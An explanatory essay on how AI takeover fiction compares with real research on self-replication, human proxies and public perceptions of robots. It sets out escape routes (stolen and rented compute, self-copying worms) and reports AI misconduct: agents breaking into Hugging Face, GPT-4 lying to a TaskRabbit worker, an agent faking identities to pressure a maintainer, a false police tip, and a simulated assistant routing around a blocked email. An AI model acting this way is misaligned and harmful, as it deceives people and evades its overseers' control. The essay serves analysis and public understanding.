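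Some agents refused to join in when others of the same design broke into Hugging Face, which is some evidence that copies won't always cooperate. *AI 2027* gives a more convincing reason for cooperation than simple loyalty between copies: the company, OpenBrain, trains them to cooperate for its own benefit. Organisations of Agent-2 copies don't work very well, so OpenBrain gives Agent-3 research problems to solve with a thousand other copies and rewards the most impressive results.

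### Stolen, rented or supplied

Outside MoogleBook, Clippy first runs on a stranger's cloud computer, which has barely enough room for it. It runs as slowly as it would on a laptop until it has broken into enough other machines to share the work. It pays nothing for the stolen computers, and their owners pay for the electricity. Clippy picks the billion that have powerful enough chips and gives itself an account on each, with a name too dull to attract attention.

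Clippy also rents computers. Cloud companies limit how much a new customer can rent and may insist on a video call with a salesperson for a large order. Clippy joins these calls with an artificial face, jokes about its bad webcam, and uses stolen identities to pass the background checks. The rented machines vary in type and have slow connections between them, so they are poor for training a new model. Clippy instead uses them to search through huge numbers of possible plans, which they do well.

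Clippy also considers earning its money honestly, by trading shares or running an outsourcing company, but it is in too much of a hurry. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) examines this slower route, arguing that AI agents could soon earn enough to keep themselves running and expand without human involvement. People are already trying out agents on share trading and freelance work. An agent that earned more than it spent on renting computers could pay for a second instance, and if it broke no laws, there would be no victim to report it to the police.

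The people who supply OpenBrain's AIs with computers want them to have more. The company controls about a fifth of the world's AI compute, and the White House draws up plans to raise that share to half by seizing rival companies' data centres. The safety team finds that Agent-2 could probably break into other servers, install copies of itself there and avoid detection, though nobody knows how well it would manage after a few weeks. Agent-4 would presumably be better at this, but it has no reason to leave OpenBrain.

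### Who controls the chips

A software AI can copy itself in hours, but it can't copy the chips it runs on. The leading models may have more than five trillion weights, according to Nolan, and they have to run in data centres, where developers can more easily monitor them and shut them down. Even an AI that no developer controls depends on cooling equipment that breaks down and on power stations that need fuel. In *AI 2027*, a single Taiwanese company still makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. Much like Radius, an AI that killed everyone this year would have plenty of coal but no way to replace what wore out.

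The scenario largely accepts this objection and gives the AI time to deal with it. Agent-5 directs human workers as they build factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The killing starts only in 2030, when the robots can do everything people used to do. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, points out that the AIs become superintelligent inside a data centre while the world outside has barely changed, so slow factory construction delays only the stage after that. This leaves humanity a couple of years in which it could cut the power. In the scenario, nobody does because people are getting rich, trust the AI's advice and fear that China would win.

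Gwern replies, much less patiently, that when governments shut down parts of the internet, they mainly stop law-abiding companies. Too many cables, satellite links and home networks remain, and the people cut off, led by gamers and cryptocurrency users, work hard to get around the blockade. This is a decent argument that the copies would be hard to cut off from one another, but it doesn't explain where new chips come from. In Gwern's story, Clippy's successor manufactures its own hardware about a week after the escape. Gwern covers this in half a sentence and mentions no factory. Chip plants take years to build, and this is where the story most needs a machine that can physically make things.

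Another way around the objection is to use models that don't need a data centre. Anthropic's researchers took a version of Gemma 4, a free Google model with 26 billion weights, and split it across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they could run it slowly. By the copy rule, a million such boxes could run about 67,000 instances. These would be far weaker than a leading model, and nobody could turn them all off with one switch.

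### What the tests have found

Researchers began measuring replication before any AI could do it from start to finish. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the separate skills an AI would need. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, two models of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, did well on tasks about obtaining compute and had mixed results on the others. Success rates on the institute's simplified replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute had no evidence that any model had tried to replicate without being told to.

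In February 2026, the international report still judged that the systems of the day could not combine all the necessary skills over a long period in the real world. In May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported that models could do both on their own. It distinguishes between people deliberately releasing a self-copying AI and an AI copying itself on its own initiative, and acknowledges that current systems may have no lasting wish to copy themselves.

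Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rate the evidence on replication as "speculative", the lowest grade on their scale, because the two studies they reviewed have conflicting results. The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely replication is. It covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it can't settle an argument about the 2026 experiments.

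In the other half of Anthropic's study, researchers set up eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices and put a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get an AI model working on each. GLM-5.2, a fairly large model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, reached all eight machines in four trials out of five. Smaller models completed individual steps but not the whole sequence. Anthropic estimated that a small model would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and that a worm of this sort would double the number of devices it controlled every few days. If it doubled every three days, it would go from one device to a million in about two months.

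Nobody has yet shown an AI model spreading by itself across television boxes. In the study, the model that ran on them was too weak to spread by itself, and the model that spread did so on cloud computers. The tests were also easier than real life. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. Gregory Kurtzer, head of the software company CIQ, called the experiment "engineered to succeed", complaining that the target machines required no password, that the researchers' own software launched the AI, and that they had explicitly told it to spread.

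Kurtzer's point about passwords is fair, though plenty of cheap gadgets are badly protected too. His point about the instructions is a reason to doubt that today's models would start spreading on their own, but a criminal could type the same instructions.

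## Acting through people

The robot in *The Terminator* takes clothes from strangers, finds addresses in a phone book, and drives and shoots without help. A software AI may be able to reach computers on every continent, but to carry a parcel or change a fuse it needs a person or a machine with moving parts, such as the drones that Clippy hijacks. A robot story can therefore do without accomplices, while the writer of a software story has to explain who did the physical work and why they agreed to do it.

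A human proxy is a person who carries out an AI's plan. The AI may have hired, persuaded, deceived or threatened them, and they may not know that an AI is involved. Following an AI's advice doesn't by itself make someone a proxy. In "A Logic Named Joe", for example, the boy who learns to counterfeit money is carrying out his own plan, and Joe has only answered his question.

### Why people comply

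Proxies differ in why they comply and in how much they know about who gives the orders and what the orders are for.

| Kind of proxy | Why they comply | What they usually know | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | They want the money | The task, but often not its purpose | Molly, *Neuromancer* |
| Persuaded | They think the request is right or good for them | That an AI is asking, but perhaps not its real motives | Caleb, *Ex Machina* |
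| Deceived | They believe something false about the job or the employer | Neither the employer nor the purpose | The typists, *Person of Interest* |
| Threatened | They fear what will happen if they refuse | Who is giving the orders, and often why | Forbin, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* |
| Devoted | They believe in the AI itself | That they serve an AI, and as much of its plan as it tells them | Root, *Person of Interest* |

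A persuaded proxy wants a reason for each new request, while a devoted one has mostly stopped asking for reasons. These kinds of proxy often overlap. For example, someone who takes a job for the money may stay in it out of fear.

An AI that impersonates a person can do that person's part itself instead of using a proxy. In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, Clippy joins a video call with an artificial face to rent computers, so it doesn't need to hire anyone to appear on camera. But impersonation can also turn the people it deceives into proxies. Clippy writes hateful posts that sound exactly like the researchers who are investigating it, and their employers fire them. The employers are deceived proxies because they remove Clippy's opponents while thinking they are protecting the company's reputation.

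### Recruits in fiction

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, Wintermute, an AI owned by a rich family's company, recruits people to help it merge with the family's other AI. The law forbids AIs to grow in this way, and a special police force enforces it. Wintermute can't remove its own restraints, so it needs people to break into the family's home on a space station and get a password spoken aloud there. Its builders made it unable to know the password.

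So Wintermute assembles a crew. Its hacker, Case, can no longer work because former employers damaged his nervous system to punish him for stealing. A man named Armitage pays for surgery to repair it, then tells Case that the surgeons also left slowly dissolving sacs of poison in his blood vessels, which will be removed if he finishes the job. At first Case doesn't know that he is working for an AI.

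Armitage doesn't fit any row of the table. Wintermute built his personality on top of the ruined mind of a soldier, Corto, so there was hardly anyone left to hire or persuade. Even so, the proxy fails late in the job. Corto's memories return, Armitage falls apart, and Wintermute kills him.

In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), people know that a computer is in charge. The American government gives control of its nuclear missiles to Colossus, a computer sealed inside a mountain, and makes it impossible to switch off. Colossus and its Soviet counterpart demand a permanent link to each other. When the two governments cut the connection, the computers launch missiles, and after that almost everyone obeys. Colossus has no body, so it orders people to install the cameras that watch its designer, Charles Forbin, and to shoot a Soviet scientist.

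People also plot against Colossus. Forbin arranges for a colleague to carry messages for him by convincing Colossus that she is his mistress and that they need privacy at night. Technicians secretly disarm missiles during routine maintenance, but Colossus finds out and detonates two missiles in their silos. It wins only by watching people constantly, because frightened people obey only the orders it can check.

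In the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016), two rival AIs act through nearly every kind of human proxy. The Machine, which the programmer Harold Finch built to predict terrorist attacks, watches New York through cameras and phones. It calls Finch on public telephones and gives him a code for someone's identity number. He and a former soldier, John Reese, then work out whether that person is about to be a victim or a killer. Both men know what the Machine is and agree with what it is doing. Root, a hacker and hired killer, starts as their enemy but comes to treat the Machine almost as a god and follows the instructions it gives her by phone. Samaritan, the rival AI, has a director who is just as devoted to it, and field agents who go where it sends them.

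The strangest proxies in the series are office workers. Finch programmed the Machine to erase its memories every night so that it couldn't grow too powerful. In the 2013 episode "Zero Day", the Machine has invented a businessman, founded a company in his name and hired people to retype its memories, which it prints as pages of code before they are erased. The typists earn a normal wage and have no indication that they are preserving an AI's memories.

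Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina*, escapes her rooms by persuading Caleb to help her, and could not have got out without him. Caleb believes he has come to judge whether Ava is conscious, but Nathan later tells him the real test was whether she could get Caleb to help her escape. She causes power cuts that stop the cameras, and uses the time to warn Caleb that Nathan is lying.

Ava's body still helps her in *Ex Machina*, so the film doesn't prove that an AI can do without one. Her body is little use for breaking out of a locked room, but her face is extremely effective at winning over Caleb, and Nathan more or less admits that he based it on Caleb's taste in pornography. In *Her*, Samantha wins Theodore's love with only a voice, and the trouble starts when they try to add a body. Isabella, a young woman moved by their relationship, volunteers to stand in for Samantha on a date, wearing an earpiece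 and a tiny camera. Theodore can't go through with it, and Isabella leaves in tears.

### One reply a second

Gwern's story has few scenes between people and the AI, and mostly treats persuasion as a matter of quantity. A Clippy instance can write one reply a second. It waits an hour on average before answering each person, since an instant answer would look suspicious. The number of people it can keep busy follows from a short calculation:

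people occupied = replies per second × seconds each person waits

If one instance of Clippy writes a reply every second and answers each message within an hour, it can keep about 3,600 people in conversation at once. If it had to answer within ten minutes, the number would fall to 600. With an hour to answer, the number doubles if people also take an hour to write back, because each conversation needs only one reply every two hours.

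Clippy could reach more people by copying itself. It has room for 200,000 full-size instances, which could occupy 720 million people between them. If it ran 20 million compressed instances instead, they could in theory handle 72 billion, far more people than exist. In practice the total would be lower, because connections are slow and many instances have other work.

The figure counts conversations, though, and a person can argue with a stranger online all day without doing anything the stranger wants. In the story, Gwern calls Clippy's control over people "relatively weak" and compares it to a nudge. That is enough to distract people, and Clippy mainly needs them to be too angry or busy to notice what it is doing. But getting someone to drive across town and unlock a door takes more than one message an hour.

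For more useful work, Clippy pays, deceives and threatens people. It buys computer time through "human cutouts", an espionage term for go-betweens who hide the real buyer, and pays some computer users to hack themselves. It designs a personal ideology for anyone who spends enough time online. If someone is slow to accept it, Clippy releases embarrassing material from their phone or email, some of it true. It also blackmails the owners of computers it has broken into.

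Clippy even uses the emergency services. Before its drones attack LevAIthan, it sends bomb threats and a manifesto and arranges environmental lawsuits, so the attack looks like the work of human extremists. Firefighters and soldiers rush to the site as they were trained to, and their response ensures that nobody repairs the computer.

### People talk

Human proxies are much less reliable than drones. They gossip, ask what a job is for, demand more money and change their minds. They may also go to the police and expose everyone they know about.

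The risk of exposure grows quickly with the number of people who know the secret. Suppose that each person has a 1% chance of revealing it in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that *n* people all keep quiet for a year is then 0.99ⁿ. This is about 90% for ten people, 37% for 100, and less than 1% for 500. The 1% is only an illustration, but even loyal people are unlikely to keep a secret for long if enough of them know it.

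A fast plan is less likely to leak. At the same rate, 500 people have about a 91% chance of keeping quiet for a week, which is roughly how long Clippy takes. But a fast plan also leaves the AI little time to find suitable people and win their trust. A slow plan like the one in *AI 2027* allows plenty of time for that, but also more time for leaks. In that scenario, someone tells the press about Agent-4.

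A better answer is that most proxies don't need to know a secret. The typists in *Person of Interest* could describe their work to anyone and reveal nothing, because each sees only an ordinary job. One person rents a garage, another collects a parcel and leaves it there, and a third connects some equipment by following a manual. The calculation then applies only to those who know what the garage is for, and perhaps nobody does. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, describes the same problem on websites where agents hire people, where a filter that checks each task separately will miss a harmful combination of harmless-looking steps.

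*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers the possible legal consequences of AI agents hiring people. An agent that does so gains all of its workers' physical abilities, including driving and meeting others face to face. A user gives the agent a goal, and the agent divides it into tasks and assigns one to each worker. Responsibility is then spread among them, and there may be nobody who both intended the crime and carried it out.

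An AI can do only so much by hiring people for seemingly ordinary jobs. Some tasks, such as releasing a dangerous germ, alarm people however an employer describes them. Workers who don't know the purpose of a job also can't respond sensibly when something goes wrong. A courier who finds the garage locked, for example, may take the parcel home. The AI has to foresee such problems or stay in constant contact, and every extra instruction gives the worker another reason to wonder what the job is for.

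An AI that depends on people to act for it also has to keep them alive, fed and reasonably content, at least until it has robots to replace them, as in *AI 2027*.

### What AI agents have done with people

The best-known real case dates from 2023, when the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested an early version of GPT-4 for OpenAI. It wanted to see whether the model could get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The model asked for help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether the customer was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

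The worker was a paid and deceived proxy for GPT-4, though the task was very small. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model. The test showed that GPT-4 could invent a plausible excuse, but not that it could find and manage a worker alone.

RentAHuman, a website that the software engineers Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched on 1 February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for jobs that need a body. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*, Liteplo and Tani woke up after the launch to 130 applications from people offering their services. The site soon had more than 11,000 job advertisements. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour and another for playing exhibition badminton at $100. An agent helping to run a convention noticed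 that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

The beer delivery was harmless, but security researchers worry about how easy it was to arrange. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) points out that attackers who needed physical help have traditionally had to recruit people through criminal forums, encrypted messages or personal contacts, which was slow and risky. Software can now hire people automatically.

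RentAHuman is weak evidence of how much AIs rely on human workers. Heise online's *Rent a human* notes that people write some of the requests themselves and that others are nonsense, probably meant to create publicity. A reporter who looked for work there for two days earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). The company itself says, on the website of its investor Y Combinator, that it now uses the service for real projects, including a laundromat that an AI manages. Researchers have found both automated hiring and attempts at abuse on the site, though *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns against generalising from one young platform. Agents there also normally pursue goals set by a person or company, so a busy marketplace would show that AIs can hire people, but not that they do so for plans of their own.

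Persuasion is harder to observe outside experiments, so researchers have simulated situations where it might occur. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 into a simulated office at Anthropic as an assistant called Atlas. Atlas finds evidence that the company is about to publish a misleading safety result and reports it to the managers, who tell it to drop the matter. It later tries to email outside auditors, but the system blocks the message. AI assistants also can't post in a discussion channel shared with other companies.

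Atlas then turns to Jenny, a nervous junior researcher. It gives her a link to the evidence, explains that a human could post in the channel, and says it won't ask her to risk her career. It also keeps telling her about outsiders who are relying on the false result. When she asks for help with the wording, it drafts an innocent-sounding technical question, and she posts it. Jenny knows that Atlas is an AI and knows what it wants, so it acts through her by persuasion rather than deception.

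Another AI played Jenny and all her colleagues, so the experiment can't show how easily a real employee would give in. The researchers were also deliberately looking for troubling behaviour. They couldn't measure how often models coach people this way because, as in the ordinary-job problem, each step looks reasonable and only the sequence is worrying.

Agents have put pressure on real people too. Lynch and colleagues mention one that offered a change to matplotlib, a free program for drawing graphs. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision. The agent was trying to turn him into a threatened proxy by attacking his reputation.

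A more serious attempt came in July 2026, during a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real public software project. A human had to approve the change, so the agent researched the people in charge, invented several online identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to accept it. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, but the maintainer still refused to accept the change.

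This is the closest real match to the fiction, because the agent impersonated someone to try to get an unwitting person to act for it, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. It is also good evidence for the objection that people can refuse. AISI found no resulting harm but warned that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being alert, and a busier maintainer might have clicked the button.

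Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that unsanctioned actions of some kind occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. This isn't a rate for ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off filters against hacking, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means. AISI also couldn't tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to the word "rogue" because people had asked the system to hack. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, is more worried, because agents from several developers have chosen methods that nobody authorised. Mitchell is right that people set the task, but asking an agent to break into a simulated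 network doesn't authorise it to lie to a volunteer outside that network.

An AI can also try to act through an institution, by putting false information into a process that people already follow. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) includes a small example. Anthropic had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It filled in the form for tips, claiming to have seen someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

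Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports a separate case in which a model sent forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic says the cases in its report had minimal real-world effects, and it has suspended live internet access for its internal tests.

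The Philadelphia tip impersonated a witness, but the police site marked it as spam and nobody investigated it, so the model never gained a proxy. Nothing suggests that the tip was meant to influence the case, since the model was making up an example of what a visitor to the site might do. Still, tip forms are there so that strangers can get the police to investigate something. According to CBS News, Anthropic didn't tell the police until 7 October, and a more convincing tip could have sent a detective to somebody's door long before then.

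## Does the robot image mislead?

Many people in the AI risk community think that decades of robot films have taught the public to expect the wrong kind of AI. Set out as premises, their argument is:

1. Popular fiction gives AI a human body by default.
2. Audiences carry the features of that body into what they expect of real AI.
3. Those features (one place, one individual, its own hands, an obvious enemy) are wrong for the AI most to be feared.
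4. The robot image therefore hides escape by copying, replication and human proxies.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI and other large-scale dangers, makes most of the argument in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. It treats worry about robots as a misconception and complains about news stories illustrated with evil-looking armed machines. It says that a superhuman AI whose goals conflict with ours "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection". Such an AI could outsmart the financial markets, then pay or manipulate people who had no idea what they were working for. The article covers these human proxies but doesn't mention copying.

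Armstrong is blunter in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *AI risk summary published in "The Conversation"*, where he writes that the risks "in no way resemble the popular image of the Terminator".

In *Untold AI*, Noessel repeats the institute's point about robots, but he doesn't think copying is important. He lists "AI will be replicable" among the lessons of science fiction that AI professionals don't share. He reasons that copying a beneficial AI does no harm, so the AI's goals matter more. That is true but incomplete, because copying also affects whether anyone can correct a mistake about those goals.

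The counts of fictional AIs support premise 1 fairly well for films but less well for novels. News pictures could spread the robot image to people who never watch the films. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute says of the institute's early years, "Every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it." Maggie Mustaklem, an Oxford researcher interviewed in the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots*, compares a robot photo above a story about language models to a photo of a pear above a story about apples.

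However, *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs* (2025) examined 818 images from articles about AI in six German print publications and found more human figures than robots. Both accounts may be right, since an article about AI taking over the world is more likely to include a picture of the Terminator than an article about AI in offices is.

### Do people picture a robot?

Premise 2 is the hardest to establish, because it concerns what audiences believe. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019), in *Scary Robots*, analysed an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. Of these, 85% had heard of AI. Before seeing a definition, they were asked how they would describe it to a friend, and 622 answered. About 42% described computers doing things like learning or making decisions, and 25% mentioned robots.

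Cave and colleagues summarise the 25% as people who "thought it meant robots", which slightly overstates the count, because someone who writes that AI controls computers and robots has mentioned robots without confusing them with AI. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, and the works they named were all films or television series. Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* had the most mentions, with six, and *The Terminator* had two. Films could still have influenced people's answers, since people often forget where they got a mental picture.

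People can fear a takeover without being shown a robot. One of the eight hopes and fears in the survey was that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us. The wording didn't mention robots, but 44% of people had come across the idea, and 45% were concerned about it, compared with 7% who were excited.

Cave and colleagues also think the robot image is a problem, but for a different reason from the AI risk community. They worry that it makes people think about robots with guns when they should be thinking about algorithmic bias, in which software treats some groups of people unfairly.

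Americans mentioned robots even more often. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, surveyed 1,222 people in spring 2020 and asked them to describe AI in one word. Robots or androids were the answer for 36.7%. But when asked whether they thought of AI as having a body, only 16.3% said yes, while 18.9% thought of it as disembodied and 51.2% said it depended on the context. Many of these people probably said "robot" just because it was the handiest example of AI. This is the best evidence against premise 2, at least in its simple form.

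Chatbots may since have replaced robots as the kind of AI people think of first. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, a February 2026 survey, 29% of Americans said chatbots were the first type of AI that came to mind, and 8% gave answers about robots and science fiction. Pew had not asked this before, and the 2020 survey asked a different question, so its 37% can't be directly compared with Pew's 8%. Pew also found that the share of Americans who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 47% in June 2025.

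Robots still come up when people imagine the future. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest, half before ChatGPT came out and half afterwards. Fifty mentioned science fiction without prompting. Asked to imagine a very bad future, many named *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or *Black Mirror*. One student said *The Terminator* had influenced them even though they had never seen it.

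Only two of the students considered science fiction highly realistic, and six considered it entirely unrealistic. Most thought it exaggerated real problems, and they tended to put the worst outcomes one or two hundred years away. The second group relied less on films because they had used AI themselves. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns sound like science fiction. That would hurt the AI risk community whether or not the AI it warns about has a body.

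### Does fiction change what people believe?

Interviews and surveys can't show whether films caused a belief, but experiments can come closer. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 1,936 American adults into groups. Some saw pictures of menacing film AIs: a Terminator, the Skynet logo and the robot Ultron from the *Avengers* films. Others saw real household robots, images of the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, or no pictures. Some also read a sentence about AI's benefits, its dangers or both. Everyone then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it.

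The pictures alone made no significant difference, but they had a small effect in combination with the text. On a scale from 0 to 4, support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film AIs and read that AI could end humanity. It was highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Alexa and Siri and read that AI could improve lives. However, showing people a picture once is a weak test of how a lifetime of watching films affects them.

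In Good Authority, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young describe their survey of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Calling the weapons "killer robots" didn't make people more opposed to them, and neither did asking first about science fiction films. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed, especially if the survey reminded them of the films first.

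Nader and colleagues compared people who thought films, television and games showed AI realistically with people who didn't. They reported that 24% of the first group thought AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of the second. The first group was less likely to say that AI could replace human jobs (54% vs. 69%) or spy on people (45% vs. 59%). These results fit the idea that fiction draws attention away from ordinary dangers, but already expecting a takeover could also make people find the films more realistic.

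Other research is also mixed. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues followed a panel of Americans over time and found that watching science fiction was related to changes in support for AI only under certain conditions. A Hungarian literature review, *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, concludes that the effect of these portrayals on the public depends heavily on context.

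None of these studies tests premise 2 directly. They measure support, fear or the first word that comes to mind, but the argument is about whether people expect an AI to be in one place and to stop when someone destroys its body. A researcher could ask people what would happen if the police found a dangerous AI's computer and smashed it, and compare the answers of robot-film fans with everyone else's. Until someone does, it is reasonable to believe that robot films give people a ready-made picture of AI, but not that they leave most people with false beliefs about how AI works.

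### The dispute over the Terminator

The Terminator films are an awkward example of a misleading robot image, because their robots work for Skynet, which is software. In March 2021 the journalist Matthew Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* on the podcast *The Weeds* and asked his guest, Kelsey Piper, whether the danger was real. Piper, who writes about AI risk, said the danger didn't look much like the Terminator, and that stories about robots with a deep loathing for humanity had damaged work on the problem.

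In 2022 the pseudonymous writer skluug replied to Yglesias on the Effective Altruism Forum that the honest answer was yes. The case for worrying about AI rests on two claims, that it may become more powerful than people and that it may not share their goals. According to skluug, these claims also make the films' plot believable.

Skynet attacks humans to protect itself, not because it hates them. In the first *Terminator* film it decides that all humans are a threat, and in the second it fights back when its operators panic and try to switch it off. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running and gain resources, because both help it reach the goal. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. Similarly, HAL turns on the crew in *2001* because it thinks being shut down would endanger the mission.

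Skluug also thinks denying the resemblance confuses people. If a speaker says the danger is nothing like the Terminator and then describes machines killing everyone, listeners may wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something. Skluug accepts that the films are wrong about time travel and that a war against a superintelligent enemy would be more one-sided than the one they show, but that imbalance would make the real danger worse than the Terminator rather than unlike it.

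Yglesias agrees with skluug. In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, he argues that the important part of the films is Skynet's nuclear attack, which happens off screen. He thinks the films also show why the problem is hard to solve. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor tries to prevent Skynet by destroying the research behind it, but the third film reveals that she only delayed it. Yglesias points out that rival armed forces would keep developing such systems even if one laboratory were destroyed.

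Yglesias also gives the clearest example of the robot image misleading someone, although he is defending the films. He quotes a BBC article that dismissed the Terminator scenario partly because AI systems were "a long way off being able to control a body". He calls this a red herring, since a computer can launch a missile without a body. A reader who accepted the BBC's reasoning would feel safe for the wrong reason, as expected from premise 4.

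Yglesias's own advice shows that the robot image makes AI risk harder to explain. He imagines someone at a party asking an AI safety researcher whether the work is about something like the Terminator. The researcher says "Basically!" and immediately adds that nobody is worried about androids with shotguns.

Critics on the forum gave this problem more weight than skluug had. They objected that the films spend hours on physical fights that humans can win and only minutes on Skynet's decision. Skluug admitted that the robots were the biggest omission from the original post, but replied that people can at least picture a robot army. Piper had preferred a comparison with the cigarette company Philip Morris, but skluug thought it would give listeners nothing to picture.

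Much of the disagreement depended on whom the speaker is trying to convince. Engineers and government officials may stop listening to anything that sounds like a film, and some might assume the speaker got the idea from one. The wider public, whose support a large research programme would need, may respond better to a familiar story. One commenter who often explained AI risk to people said that listeners had no trouble setting aside the time travel and the humanoid robots. Skluug withdrew a charge that rejecting the comparison was fundamentally dishonest, reasoning that whether one thing is "like" another depends so much on the listener.

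Neither side had much evidence beyond experience. The Terminator seems a reasonable way to start a conversation, because the speaker can explain the difference between Skynet and its robots. It works less well as a picture above a news story, where nobody can explain the difference.

### The claim that AI won't want power

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun reject the Terminator scenario because of the motives it gives AI, not the body. They argue that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate because the two went together in our own evolution. Natural selection gave animals an instinct to survive, but AI never went through it. Even among animals, intelligence doesn't always bring a struggle for power. Female Asian elephants, for example, are clever and live in cooperative groups without a clear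 hierarchy.

If Zador and LeCun are right, Clippy is as unrealistic as the Terminator, and replacing the robot with software only gives people something else to fear needlessly. They think the real dangers are weapons, lost jobs and growing inequality.

The usual reply is that an AI doesn't need a desire for power to be dangerous. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists answers similar arguments from the writers Steven Pinker and Michael Shermer by saying that serious experts worry about misaligned goals, not an evil or domineering machine. The Future of Life Institute compares the danger to people flooding an anthill when they build a hydroelectric dam, even though they don't hate the ants or want to rule them.

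Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence doesn't create goals. But they also say it can "serve whatever goals we set for it", which assumes that people can set goals without unwanted side effects. The agents that broke into Hugging Face to pass a test were pursuing the goal they had been given, but their makers had not authorised the break-in. Cheating on a test is much less serious than taking over the world, but the incident shows that an AI can get out of control without any sign of an instinct to dominate.

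### Robots as metaphors

Hermann objects to reading fictional robots as forecasts because, she argues, they often stand for people. Data's struggle for recognition in *Star Trek* is about what it means to be accepted as an equal human being. The torture of discarded robots in *A.I.* represents cruelties that people inflict on one another, and *Ex Machina* shows men who design a woman to please them. Complaining that the mind of Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina*, ought to leave the house as a file would miss the film's point.

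Hermann reads fictional software in the same way. For her, all-powerful systems such as Skynet and Colossus express the helplessness of individuals facing a dictatorship or a huge organisation. So her argument gives no reason to prefer either fictional robots or fictional software as a guide to real AI.

Hermann is stricter about works that are supposed to inform people. *Ghost in the Machine* (2019), a documentary about whether machines could be conscious, includes fictional scenes in which a child actor plays an AI that tries to trick a researcher into letting it out. She thinks these scenes hide the fact that people design and build AI systems. In her view, the real risks come from governments and companies that use AI to score, monitor, manipulate and exploit people.

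This is a good defence of the films as art, but a writer's intentions don't determine what an audience remembers. Hermann's 2021 account of the risks also leaves little room for AI agents that do things nobody asked for. She would have a good reply about Hugging Face, though, because people at OpenAI chose to reduce the models' safeguards and let the testing continue after the first warnings, decisions that a story about a rogue program can hide.

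Hermann, like Zador and LeCun, thinks frightening stories about the future distract people from present harms. The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi and his colleagues tested a version of this claim. They found that people who read warnings about AI destroying humanity remained just as aware of AI's immediate dangers, as Huber reports for the University of Zurich. The study concerned warnings about catastrophe, not robots in particular, and it can't show how politicians or newspapers divide their attention. But it weakens the idea that people can worry about only one kind of danger at a time.

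### What the software image hides

An AI that moves through computer networks still depends on chips, power stations and maintenance, though it can seem to have no physical weaknesses. Someone who thinks of it as pure code may overlook the most practical ways to control it, such as keeping track of who owns the chips.

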